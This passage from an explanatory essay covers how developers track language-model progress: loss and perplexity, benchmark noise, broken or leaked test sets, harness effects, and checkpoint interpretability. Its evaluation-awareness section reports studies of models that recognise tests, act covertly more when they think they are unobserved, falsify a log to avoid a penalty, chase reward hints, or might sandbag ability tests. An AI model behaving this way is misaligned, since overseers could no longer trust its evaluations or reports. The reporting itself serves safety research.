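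This matters for the proposed limits because companies' products will still become more capable if they stop lowering the loss of their base models but continue to improve everything else. Vladimir Ivanov estimated the size of this improvement in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (30 November 2026). He used models with public weights because anyone can compute their perplexity.

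He measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organization Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks. He included every reasoning model for which he could find both an ECI score and the base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on his machine. That left 19 models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026.

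Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of each base model on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. Each mixture contained three datasets, and all the text was newer than the training data of any of the models, so none of them could have memorized it. He adjusted the results for the differences between tokenizers. Then he fitted a linear equation to the 19 models:

$$\text{ECI} = a + b \cdot (\text{log-perplexity of the base model}) + c \cdot (\text{release date})$$

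He can answer his question with the coefficient *c*, which is the expected difference in ECI between two finished models released a year apart whose base models have the same log-perplexity. The wide range of model sizes helps him estimate *c*, because a small recent model can match the perplexity of a large older one. Without such pairs, lower perplexity and a later date would nearly always go together, and he could not separate their effects.

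Ivanov found that *c* was 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The equation accounted for 90 percent of the variation in ECI among the 19 models. He also applied Epoch's method to the best open-weight models of the reasoning era and found that their scores had risen by 13.3 points a year. Progress with the base model's perplexity held fixed was therefore 52 percent as fast as open-weight progress overall, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent.

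The comparison is with the open-weight frontier. Epoch estimates the trend for the whole frontier at 16.6 points a year, and 6.9 is 42 percent of that.

Ivanov's results also bear on Ord's objection. Perplexities on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the main result changed little when he used web text instead of code. This suggests that testing on code isn't necessarily misleading when the models are recent and public. The objection could still apply to OpenAI's graph, because it goes back to GPT-3.5 and Ivanov's oldest model dates from January 2025.

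If the estimate carried over to the leading companies, a cap on the perplexity of base models could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov says that this is far from certain. OpenAI and its competitors don't release the weights he would need to repeat the measurement on their models. A cap would also lead companies to put more money and people into post-training and into letting models reason for longer, which might push the rate above 6.9 points a year. But these methods might run out of things to improve in a base model that no longer gets better. The data come from a period without a cap, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

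The coefficient also doesn't isolate post-training, because it covers everything that improved over time at equal perplexity. A company that added many exam-style questions late in pretraining might raise its benchmark scores with almost no effect on the loss for web pages or code. The sample is only 19 models, and they are not independent observations because models from one laboratory often share methods. Ivanov tried several variations of the analysis. Limiting it to a single laboratory's models changed the estimate most, but 52 percent stayed within the error bars in every variation.

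The index also adds uncertainty. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares ECI to IQ. The size of a point depends on the statistical model's assumptions, so the increase in ability that ten points represent may differ between levels. Ivanov divides one rate in ECI points by another, which removes the problem only if both rates come from roughly the same part of the scale. They may not, because his 19 models include small ones, while the frontier trend follows the best models.

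A cap would also give companies a reason to make their perplexity look worse than it is. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, no matter how capable it is, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs there. Less conspicuously, a company could make its model slightly less confident about every token, which would raise the loss without changing the model's first choice. An inspector who could obtain the model's probabilities could correct for a uniform change like this, but probably not for every trick.

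### Forecasting a named ability

Pachocki's table looks like a list of thresholds, and earlier research had found a similar pattern. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, showed that some abrupt gains persist when the metric changes. The researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same data. On several tests, including the exam collection MMLU and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, all three models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On other tests, scores rose steadily from the start. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well.

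If a model with 6 billion weights starts to solve grade-school problems at a loss of 2.2, its developer can estimate when a larger model in the same series will do so, because loss is much easier to extrapolate than the benchmark score. This works only if the models share the same data, tokenizer and architecture. Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 and OpenAI's of 0.76 were measured on different texts with different tokenizers, so no one can put them on a common scale.

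A threshold also doesn't help anyone predict an ability before it first appears. Scores stay at chance until the loss reaches the threshold, so they don't show where it lies. Pachocki says of his own figures that it wasn't clear in advance that these abilities would appear at those losses, and he doesn't know what models with losses between 0.68 and 0.70 will be able to do. OpenAI may not be testing for those abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on the graph.

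The link between 0.76 and new mathematics is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI's models improved in many ways between 2023 and 2026, so, as Mowshowitz points out, the lower perplexity need not have caused the jump in mathematics. Comparing a few models from one company, with abilities assigned to them afterwards, can't separate the effect of lower loss from that of post-training or longer reasoning. A stronger test would give several base models with different losses the same post-training and the same open problems.

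Forecasts of ordinary benchmark scores have a mixed record. Developers usually train a series of small models, predict the loss of a larger one from its size and data, and then convert that loss into a score with a curve fitted to the small models. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined published results for 46 tasks to see how often this conversion works. Performance followed a smooth, predictable trend on only 39 percent of them. On the others, it jumped, got worse with scale, changed direction, or was too noisy to show a trend. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the relationship between loss and score.

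The 39 percent doesn't measure how often forecasts succeed at a large AI company, because the models in these experiments were small and many tests were too hard for them. A company can choose tests with less noisy scores and keep its training recipe constant. But the failures still matter for forecasting dangerous or surprising abilities, because by definition the smaller models don't have them yet.

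Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. Working at Apple, they kept the ratio of training tokens to weights fixed and predicted accuracy directly from the training budget *C*, without going through the loss. On several popular benchmarks, the logarithm of the accuracy *Q* followed a simple power law:

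$$-\ln Q = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

In an invented example, α = 0.2 and a model answers half the questions correctly, so −ln *Q* is 0.69. Ten times the budget multiplies this by 10^−0.2, or 0.63, which gives 0.44 and an accuracy of 65 percent. A hundred times the budget gives 76 percent. Krajewski and colleagues found that the direct method extrapolated better than the usual two-step method, in which an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score.

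Their result is compatible with the 39 percent. Krajewski and colleagues worked with a controlled recipe and well-known tests, while Lourie and colleagues used whatever combinations of models and tasks were in the published data. Benchmark scores can be predictable under the right conditions, but loss is not necessarily the best predictor. The formula does not work for tasks on which every small model scores zero, such as open mathematics problems for most of OpenAI's history, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

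### When equal or lower loss leads to different results

The failures described so far were in forecasts from small models to large ones. In other experiments, researchers compared models directly and found that a model with the same loss as another, or a lower one, did worse after further training.

Liu, Xie, Li and Ma (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, used simplified artificial text with a known minimum loss, so they could train several models to that minimum and then test how well each could be adapted to a new task. Results differed at the same loss when they used a larger model or changed the training algorithm. When they kept training after the loss had stopped falling, the model continued to become more useful.

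The models differed in flatness, an internal signal of how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Flatter models transferred better to new tasks. Liu and colleagues also proved that the random variation between batches in ordinary training pushes a model toward flatter solutions.

Real models don't reach the lowest possible loss on web text, so this experiment describes a limiting case. It suggests that if large models approach the unknown floor Pachocki mentions, their losses could differ less, and properties that loss doesn't measure could account for more of the differences in ability.

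Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case in which more pretraining made a model worse after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. They compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, taken after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoint was the better base model, but after both had received the same kind of instruction tuning, it scored more than 2 percent lower than the earlier one on several standard benchmarks.

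A single gap of that size could easily come from chance. Springer and colleagues support their explanation with controlled experiments, in which they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and then fine-tuned them or added random noise to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more damage a change of a given size did. Further pretraining kept lowering the loss but also made the weights more fragile, and beyond some point the added fragility outweighed the benefit of the lower loss.

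It isn't clear how far this applies to the largest models. OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight, while the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 was trained on about 170. Developers can also fine-tune more gently, though the model then learns less. Still, a team that chose its base checkpoint by loss alone would have chosen the wrong one here. To find out which checkpoint works best after fine-tuning, the team has to fine-tune several briefly and compare the results, which takes far less compute than pretraining.

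### What loss says about behavior

The OPT models show a loose link between loss and behavior. Early in pretraining, models of every size learned to assign higher probability to grammatical sentences with false content. Only the larger ones eventually learned to make such sentences less probable. A base model with a high loss is thus more likely to be fluent and wrong. This describes its average competence, and as the copying theorem showed, a model with a near-perfect average can still get a particular input wrong.

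Whether a finished model follows instructions, admits uncertainty or exploits a flaw in a test depends heavily on post-training. The base model's loss is measured before then, so it cannot reflect later changes. For example, reinforcement learning led SmolLM3 to write long chains of reasoning in the mode meant for short answers. A developer could measure the finished model's loss on the same held-out text, but the result would be hard to interpret. Post-training teaches a model to answer in a certain way instead of continuing text as its original author would have, so its loss on ordinary documents can rise even as it becomes more useful.

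Pachocki connects lower loss with behavior only in general terms. He expects more capable models to recognize more often that they are being tested or trained, which researchers call evaluation awareness. He also expects current auditing methods, including reading a model's written reasoning, to become less reliable. These forecasts are about how hard the models will be to check, and they don't link honesty or any other trait to a particular loss. He therefore proposes that developers agree on separate norms for testing how their models behave and for challenging a new model's safety case before they first use it.

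## How far benchmark scores can be trusted during training

A benchmark requires the model to do a task, which a measurement of loss does not. If the task is to write a program, the scoring software runs the program to see whether it works. A developer can give every checkpoint the same tasks and score them the same way, so large regressions are easy to see. If a model solved 80 percent of 500 tasks last week and solves 60 percent today, a sampling error of a few points can't explain the drop, and the team has good reason to check what changed in the data, the learning rate or the scoring software. Small changes are harder to interpret, and even a large gain can come from something other than a better model.

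### Noise between checkpoints

A model that is nearly undecided on a question may get it right at one checkpoint and wrong at the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much this moves scores. Over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-weight models, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a fixed set of school science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 points.

One way to measure a benchmark's noise is to divide the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last checkpoints by their mean. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores of several models trained with similar amounts of computing, divided by those models' mean score. Suppose eight such models score between 54 and 66 percent, with a mean of 60. The signal is 12/60, or 0.20. If the last checkpoints of one run also average 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the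 noise is 0.01 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

To find out whether the ratio matters in practice, the team used models trained on 25 different collections of text. For each benchmark, they checked how often the ranking of two small models matched the ranking of two 1-billion-weight models trained on the same collections. The ratio accounted for 63 percent of the variation between benchmarks, while signal or noise alone predicted little. They then calculated the ratio at the four sizes of Olmo 2:

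| Benchmark | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 28.2 | 47.0 | 60.4 | 27.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Minerva MATH (competition math) | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
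| Average score on all tasks | 13.9 | 3.7 | 9.3 | 2.9 |

At the smallest size, the noise on MBPP was larger than the whole gap between the best and worst models, so comparing two single checkpoints is almost useless. HellaSwag separates small models very well but becomes less useful as models improve and their scores bunch together. Averaging many benchmarks doesn't necessarily help, since the average of all tasks was far less reliable than TriviaQA alone at 32 billion weights. A benchmark with more questions isn't necessarily more reliable either, since 1,000 questions from ARC Easy, an easier set of science questions, ranked models more reliably than all of MMLU, which has more than ten times as many.

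Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models that differed only in their starting weights or the order of their data. Scores varied most across the 20 models on the same benchmarks where they changed most at the end of a run. A developer with only one run can therefore tell which benchmarks would probably give a different result in a second run.

A high ratio shows only that a benchmark separates models consistently. If some models have memorized the answers, the gap between models widens and the ratio goes up, even though the benchmark has become a worse test of ability.

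### Faulty and leaked tests

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks that Wang used, shows how serious this problem can be. Each task comes from a problem that programmers reported and fixed in an open-source Python project. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes tests it can't see. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

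OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second, closer review. The company chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious defects in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if it uses any other name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features that the model had not been asked to add.

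The 59.4 percent applies only to these 138 hard tasks, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the benchmark. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the preceding six months, so at most 2.7 points of improvement would remain.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 defective tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, with up to 15 turns for each. All three could recite parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one description and its fix when given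 only the task's ID number. OpenAI published examples but no count, so it isn't clear how many points any model gained from such leaks.

A defective task that no checkpoint can pass lowers every checkpoint's score equally, so it doesn't change how they rank. But a leaked task can raise the score partway through a run, when the model trains on a page that contains the answer. The curve then looks the same as if the model had become better at programming.

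OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but later withdrew the advice. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the 731. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 percent of the 731. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguous descriptions or overly narrow tests. The two results are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

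The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, which is higher than a model could score by solving only the sound tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 sound ones remain, but a score of 80.3 percent means about 587 passes. At least 56 passes were therefore on broken tasks, or 105 if the engineers' count is right. Some of those tasks have tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes. On others, a model might guess or remember the name that the tests require. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history.

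Keeping a benchmark private prevents most leaks but not errors in its problems. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, that experts wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The total rose after people also checked the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42 percent of the original 350. The benchmark is also less private for OpenAI, which paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it.

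### Elicitation and the test harness

A score also depends on the harness, the software that presents tasks to the model and carries out its actions. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, got the lower score with its standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes. The higher score came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its models. This harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. With it, Astra scored 96.7 percent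 even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

OpenAI had explained much of the difference two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a study of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to figure out the game again at each turn. After OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI sells the interface that provides these settings, so it has an interest in recommending them, but ARC Prize's results for Astra also support its findings.

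ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the other score to show what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent, so Astra still led, but by 55 points instead of 92.

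Changing the harness during a run will make the score curve jump without any change in the model. Keeping the same harness avoids this but can hide progress. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to build on its earlier reasoning, a harness that discards that reasoning will show little of the gain.

Sometimes a model has an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Park, Okawa and Lee (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found this in generative models trained on simple synthetic data. They could make a model manipulate a concept by intervening on its internal representations at a stage of training when normal prompting still failed. A test that relied on prompts would have shown the ability appearing later than it did. They suspect this holds for generative models in general, but results from toy data can't establish that.

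### Tests that the model recognizes

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, reported a large rise in evaluation awareness during one reinforcement-learning run. The run was part of o3's training, came before any safety training, and aimed only to improve the model's abilities. The researchers put an early and a late checkpoint through scenarios where a model could gain by misbehaving, such as by falsifying a log to avoid a penalty. They counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that the situation looked like a test of alignment, or whether it behaves as its developers intend. The rate rose from 2 percent at the early checkpoint to 20.6 percent at the late one, but stayed at zero on tests of ability.

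In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI looked more closely at the same run. The model increasingly reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it, in ability tests as well as alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, which also occurred in scenarios where reasoning length hardly changed. Later runs showed the same trend. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that changed in a related way, coming to favor hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions.

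Recognizing a test matters because it can change how a model behaves. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how Apollo, where Hobbhahn works, and OpenAI tested this by editing a model's reasoning and letting it continue. When they removed passages that mentioned being tested, the model acted covertly more often. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that had lacked them, it acted covertly less often. Both changes were statistically clear, though far from total.

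Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the tests it doesn't recognize and in 2 percent of the tests it does. If it recognizes 2 percent of the tests, the measured rate of misbehavior is 9.8 percent. If it recognizes 20.6 percent, the measured rate falls to 8.4 percent, although the model would behave no better in use. The effect could be larger, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Hobbhahn points out that if a model mentions a test in a fifth of its reasoning texts, it isn't clear how far to trust the other four fifths.

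As awareness rose during the run itself, OpenAI found that the rate of misbehavior fluctuated but showed no significant net change. After safety training, misbehavior in the scenario with the log fell from 95.2 percent at the late checkpoint to 0.7 percent in the released model, and reasoning about graders and monitors fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about being graded.

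Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, tracked evaluation awareness through a whole public training run. They gave checkpoints from every stage the same 444 harmful or adversarial requests, eight times each, and used another model to check the reasoning for mentions of a test. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned a test. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after preference tuning, and then rose by about half on average during reinforcement learning.

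Part of this pattern comes from imitation. The fine-tuning and preference-tuning datasets share 6,735 safety-related requests. For these requests, 21 percent of the fine-tuning answers mention a possible test, compared with 8 percent of the preferred answers in preference tuning. The Allen Institute did not release the rollouts from reinforcement learning, so Bharadwaj and Kirk couldn't look for a similar explanation of the later rise.

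They also summarize a study by the company Goodfire and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that open-weight models mention being tested in about 3 to 6 percent of rollouts. In those rollouts, the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Unless unspoken awareness also has an effect, even the highest figures in both ranges would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point (6 percent of 18). The comparison also mixes different requests, and models might refuse the most test-like ones anyway. When Bharadwaj and Kirk compared answers to the same request, the effect on refusals seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but the results varied a lot.

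The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which inserting reasoning about being tested had little effect on open-weight models. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that awareness increased refusals by one such model, Kimi K2.5. In another experiment it describes, researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents about how evaluations work, and the models then got better safety scores without ever mentioning a test. This result is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to correct scores by counting how often models mention being tested.

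Awareness of being tested could also distort tests of ability. A model might deliberately do badly if it expects a high score to have unwelcome consequences, and its score would then understate what it can do.

### What can be repaired

Developers can reduce the noise with little extra computation if they store the result for every question at every checkpoint, instead of only the total. They can compare checkpoints question by question, as Miller recommends, and average over neighboring checkpoints. If an audit later finds broken tasks, they can remove those tasks and recalculate the whole curve without running the model again. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging the last checkpoints raised the agreement between small and large models' rankings from 68.9 to 71.3 percent on the 30-task average. They also found that a subset of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects ranked models better than the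 full set, and that half of the 20 subjects with many labeling errors were among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios.

The largest improvement came from replacing pass-or-fail scores with bits per byte on the correct answers. For 1-billion-weight models on Minerva MATH, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.9 to 88.6. Rankings of still smaller models then matched those of the 1-billion-weight models 90 percent of the time, up from 51 percent, which is roughly chance. But this score measures how well a model predicts a given answer, and a model may do that well without being able to find the answer itself. The score is better suited to choosing pretraining data, which the Olmo 3 team used it for, than to testing a finished programming assistant.

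The way to deal with leaked test questions is to write a new test and keep it private. OpenAI recommends having experts write tasks that are never published, and mentions its own GDPval, in which trained reviewers grade the answers. Such tests are expensive, and FrontierMath showed that they need auditing too. AI agents have made audits cheaper, but in the review of SWE-bench Pro they found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did.

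To reduce the risk of missing an ability, a developer can try several harnesses and fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint on a few solved examples before testing it. If a little training raises the score sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already. But the training might have taught it something new, so the developer should also fine-tune an earlier checkpoint on the same examples and compare the results. These methods don't set an upper limit on what the model can do, because someone may find a better one after the test.

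Scores can't be corrected for evaluation awareness in a comparable way. More realistic tests help somewhat. Of the five benchmarks that Bharadwaj and Kirk used, models mentioned a test least often on the one with the most realistic requests. But Hobbhahn says that models often hold false beliefs, for instance about today's date, so an accurate scenario can look fake to them. He and his colleagues also tried removing every text that mentioned a test from the data for one training method, but awareness still rose during training. He worries that any countermeasure might only make the awareness less visible.

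A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will get the same score on every test they recognize, so adding more questions doesn't help tell them apart. An evaluator needs evidence from outside the scores. Hobbhahn describes one attempt, in which Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its behavior got worse.

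## Internal changes in saved checkpoints that the loss curve does not show

To study how a model changed internally during training, researchers can take a public series of its checkpoints, measure something finer than the average loss at each one, and compare the timing of any change with the loss curve. Much of this work uses Pythia, because each of the main Pythia models comes with 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, ten from the first 512 updates, and one for every 1,000 updates up to 143,000.

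The finer measurement can also come from the model's outputs, as accuracy on one narrow task does. Measuring activations or weights is worth the extra work if it shows a change earlier than a detailed analysis of the outputs would, or if it explains a change already visible in them.

### Grokking and induction heads

Power and colleagues reported in *Grokking* (2022) that a small network can change its solution to a task long after its training loss has stopped falling. They trained Transformers on tables of arithmetic. For division modulo 97, they used half of the table for training and the other half for testing. The network answered nearly all the training examples correctly within 1,000 updates, but it needed close to a million to do as well on the test examples. They called this delayed generalization "grokking".

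Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what happens during the delay. Their one-layer Transformer learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The trained network turns each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies *w* and combines them with identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

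Researchers use the word "circuit" for a set of components that together carry out such a computation. After Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit's frequencies, they computed the loss at earlier checkpoints, once with only those frequencies kept and once with only those removed. The loss with the circuit alone fell, and the loss without it rose, well before accuracy on new sums jumped. The circuit was therefore forming while the network still relied on memorized answers.

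People could use these progress measures to see the jump coming, but only if they already had the finished network and understood its algorithm. The jump also appeared in the loss on held-out sums when it happened, but not in the training loss. In pretraining, a model usually sees most of its text only once or a few times, so the training loss is already close to a held-out loss and developers are less likely to see the same gap.

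Some internal changes are visible in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described one in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current position. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the model has just read "Harry" again, the head raises the probability of "Potter". In models with more than one layer, these heads formed within a short period early in training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Repeated phrases are common enough for the change to affect the average loss, but nobody could have identified the induction heads from the bump alone.

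### Splitting the loss by direction

Most skills matter for too few tokens to leave a visible bump in the loss curve, and sudden improvements at different times can add up to a smooth curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to recover these improvements without deciding beforehand which skills to look for. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), splits the loss by token and by the direction in which the weights move.

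The weights of a model can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves the point from θ at checkpoint *t* to a new position at checkpoint *t* + 1. For a small move, the loss on a single token *x* changes by about

$$L(x;\theta_{t+1})-L(x;\theta_t)\approx\sum_b \langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

where the directions *b* are perpendicular to one another. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along *b*, and the second is the distance that the weights moved along *b*. Suppose the weights move 0.2 along one direction, where the slope is −1.5, and 0.1 along another, where it is +2. The contributions are −0.3 and +0.2. The token's loss falls by only 0.1, which hides a larger improvement along one direction and a setback along the other.

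The method has five steps:

1. At regular intervals, compute the direction in which the loss on a sample of training data curves most sharply, leaving out any overlap with the directions already chosen.
2. For each held-out token and each direction, add up the contributions from checkpoint to checkpoint. This gives one curve per token and direction. (The full method includes a correction for curvature, which made little difference.)
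3. Drop the directions along which the average loss rose over the run, because the weights may only have oscillated there. For each remaining direction, drop the tokens whose loss rose.
4. For each direction, have a clustering program group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.
5. Check what the tokens in each group have in common and when their curves bend most sharply.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a model with 9 million weights that they had trained to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the sum depend on a 1 carried from the column to the right. They checked whether any group of tokens consisted mainly of these digits. They also counted the groups whose curves bent most sharply after update 1,000, when the ordinary loss had leveled off.

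| What the clustering used | Share of carries in the purest group | Groups with a late bend |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each token | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by single weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with directions of sharpest curvature | 97% | 36% |

The comparison of purity gives POLCA some advantage. Clustering by ordinary loss produces one set of groups, while POLCA produces a set for each of up to 50 directions, and the table reports the purest group from any of them. The team also tuned the clustering on this task, where they knew the right answer. With as many sets to pick from, random directions produced groups that were nearly as pure, but they yielded few late bends, so the choice of directions seems to matter for finding late bends.

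The tokens' actual loss stays smooth through a late bend, so the model doesn't abruptly get better at carrying. The bend reflects a quick change in how much the movement along one direction helps with carrying. This is one of the few cases where a breakdown of the outputs would probably have missed the structure, because the ordinary loss curves for digits with and without a carry were hard to tell apart even when the researchers separated them by hand.

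They then trained a 40-million-weight model on Wikipedia and looked for grammatical patterns. Of 30 directions, 26 passed the filter, and 22 of those had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. An automatic grammar tagger produced the descriptions, and the researchers refined them by hand. The descriptions are harder to check than the carries because nobody knows which skills this model has.

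Applying POLCA to a large model would take a lot of computation. It requires calculating the curvature of the loss, and the team measured the addition model every 20 updates. By comparison, Pythia's public checkpoints are mostly 1,000 updates apart.

### A task that gets worse while the loss falls

A model can also get temporarily worse at a task while its average loss improves. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave Pythia checkpoints prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible continuation is Mary, the name that appears only once. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave Mary a higher probability than John, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

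The accuracy of the 160-million-weight model fell to 31.7 percent at update 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100 percent. Its loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.734 at update 1,000 to 2.677 at update 10,000, and was lower at each measured checkpoint than at the one before.

The dip also appeared in nine other runs with a different random seed, data order or set of starting weights, where accuracy fell to between 14.7 and 36.3 percent. Accuracy also fell below 50 percent in much larger Pythia models, to 32.3 percent with 6.9 billion weights and 42.0 percent with 12 billion.

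A user would hardly have noticed, though. At the low point, the 160-million-weight model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4 percent and the correct one 1.2 percent. On 98.7 percent of the prompts, its most probable next token was neither name. The model ranked two unlikely answers in the wrong order, which is a much smaller failure than giving "John" a high probability.

Anyone who ran these prompts on the public checkpoints would find the dip, but the internal measurements explain why it happened. At update 2,000, some attention heads were already copying the repeated name toward the output. Dahiya and Blondin selected these heads on one set of prompts, then used other prompts to test the effect of replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with no repeated name. The replacement shifted the gap between the two names' logits (the scores that a model converts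 into probabilities) by 0.80 in favor of the correct name. When they changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution followed the new name, which is good evidence that the heads copy names.

In the finished model, another head counteracts this. It attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. At the low point it did almost nothing:

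| Update | Loss | Head's attention to the second mention | Its effect on the repeated name's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.734 | 2% | −0.02 |
| 2,000 | 3.140 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 2.964 | 85% | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 2.801 | 69% | −4.59 |

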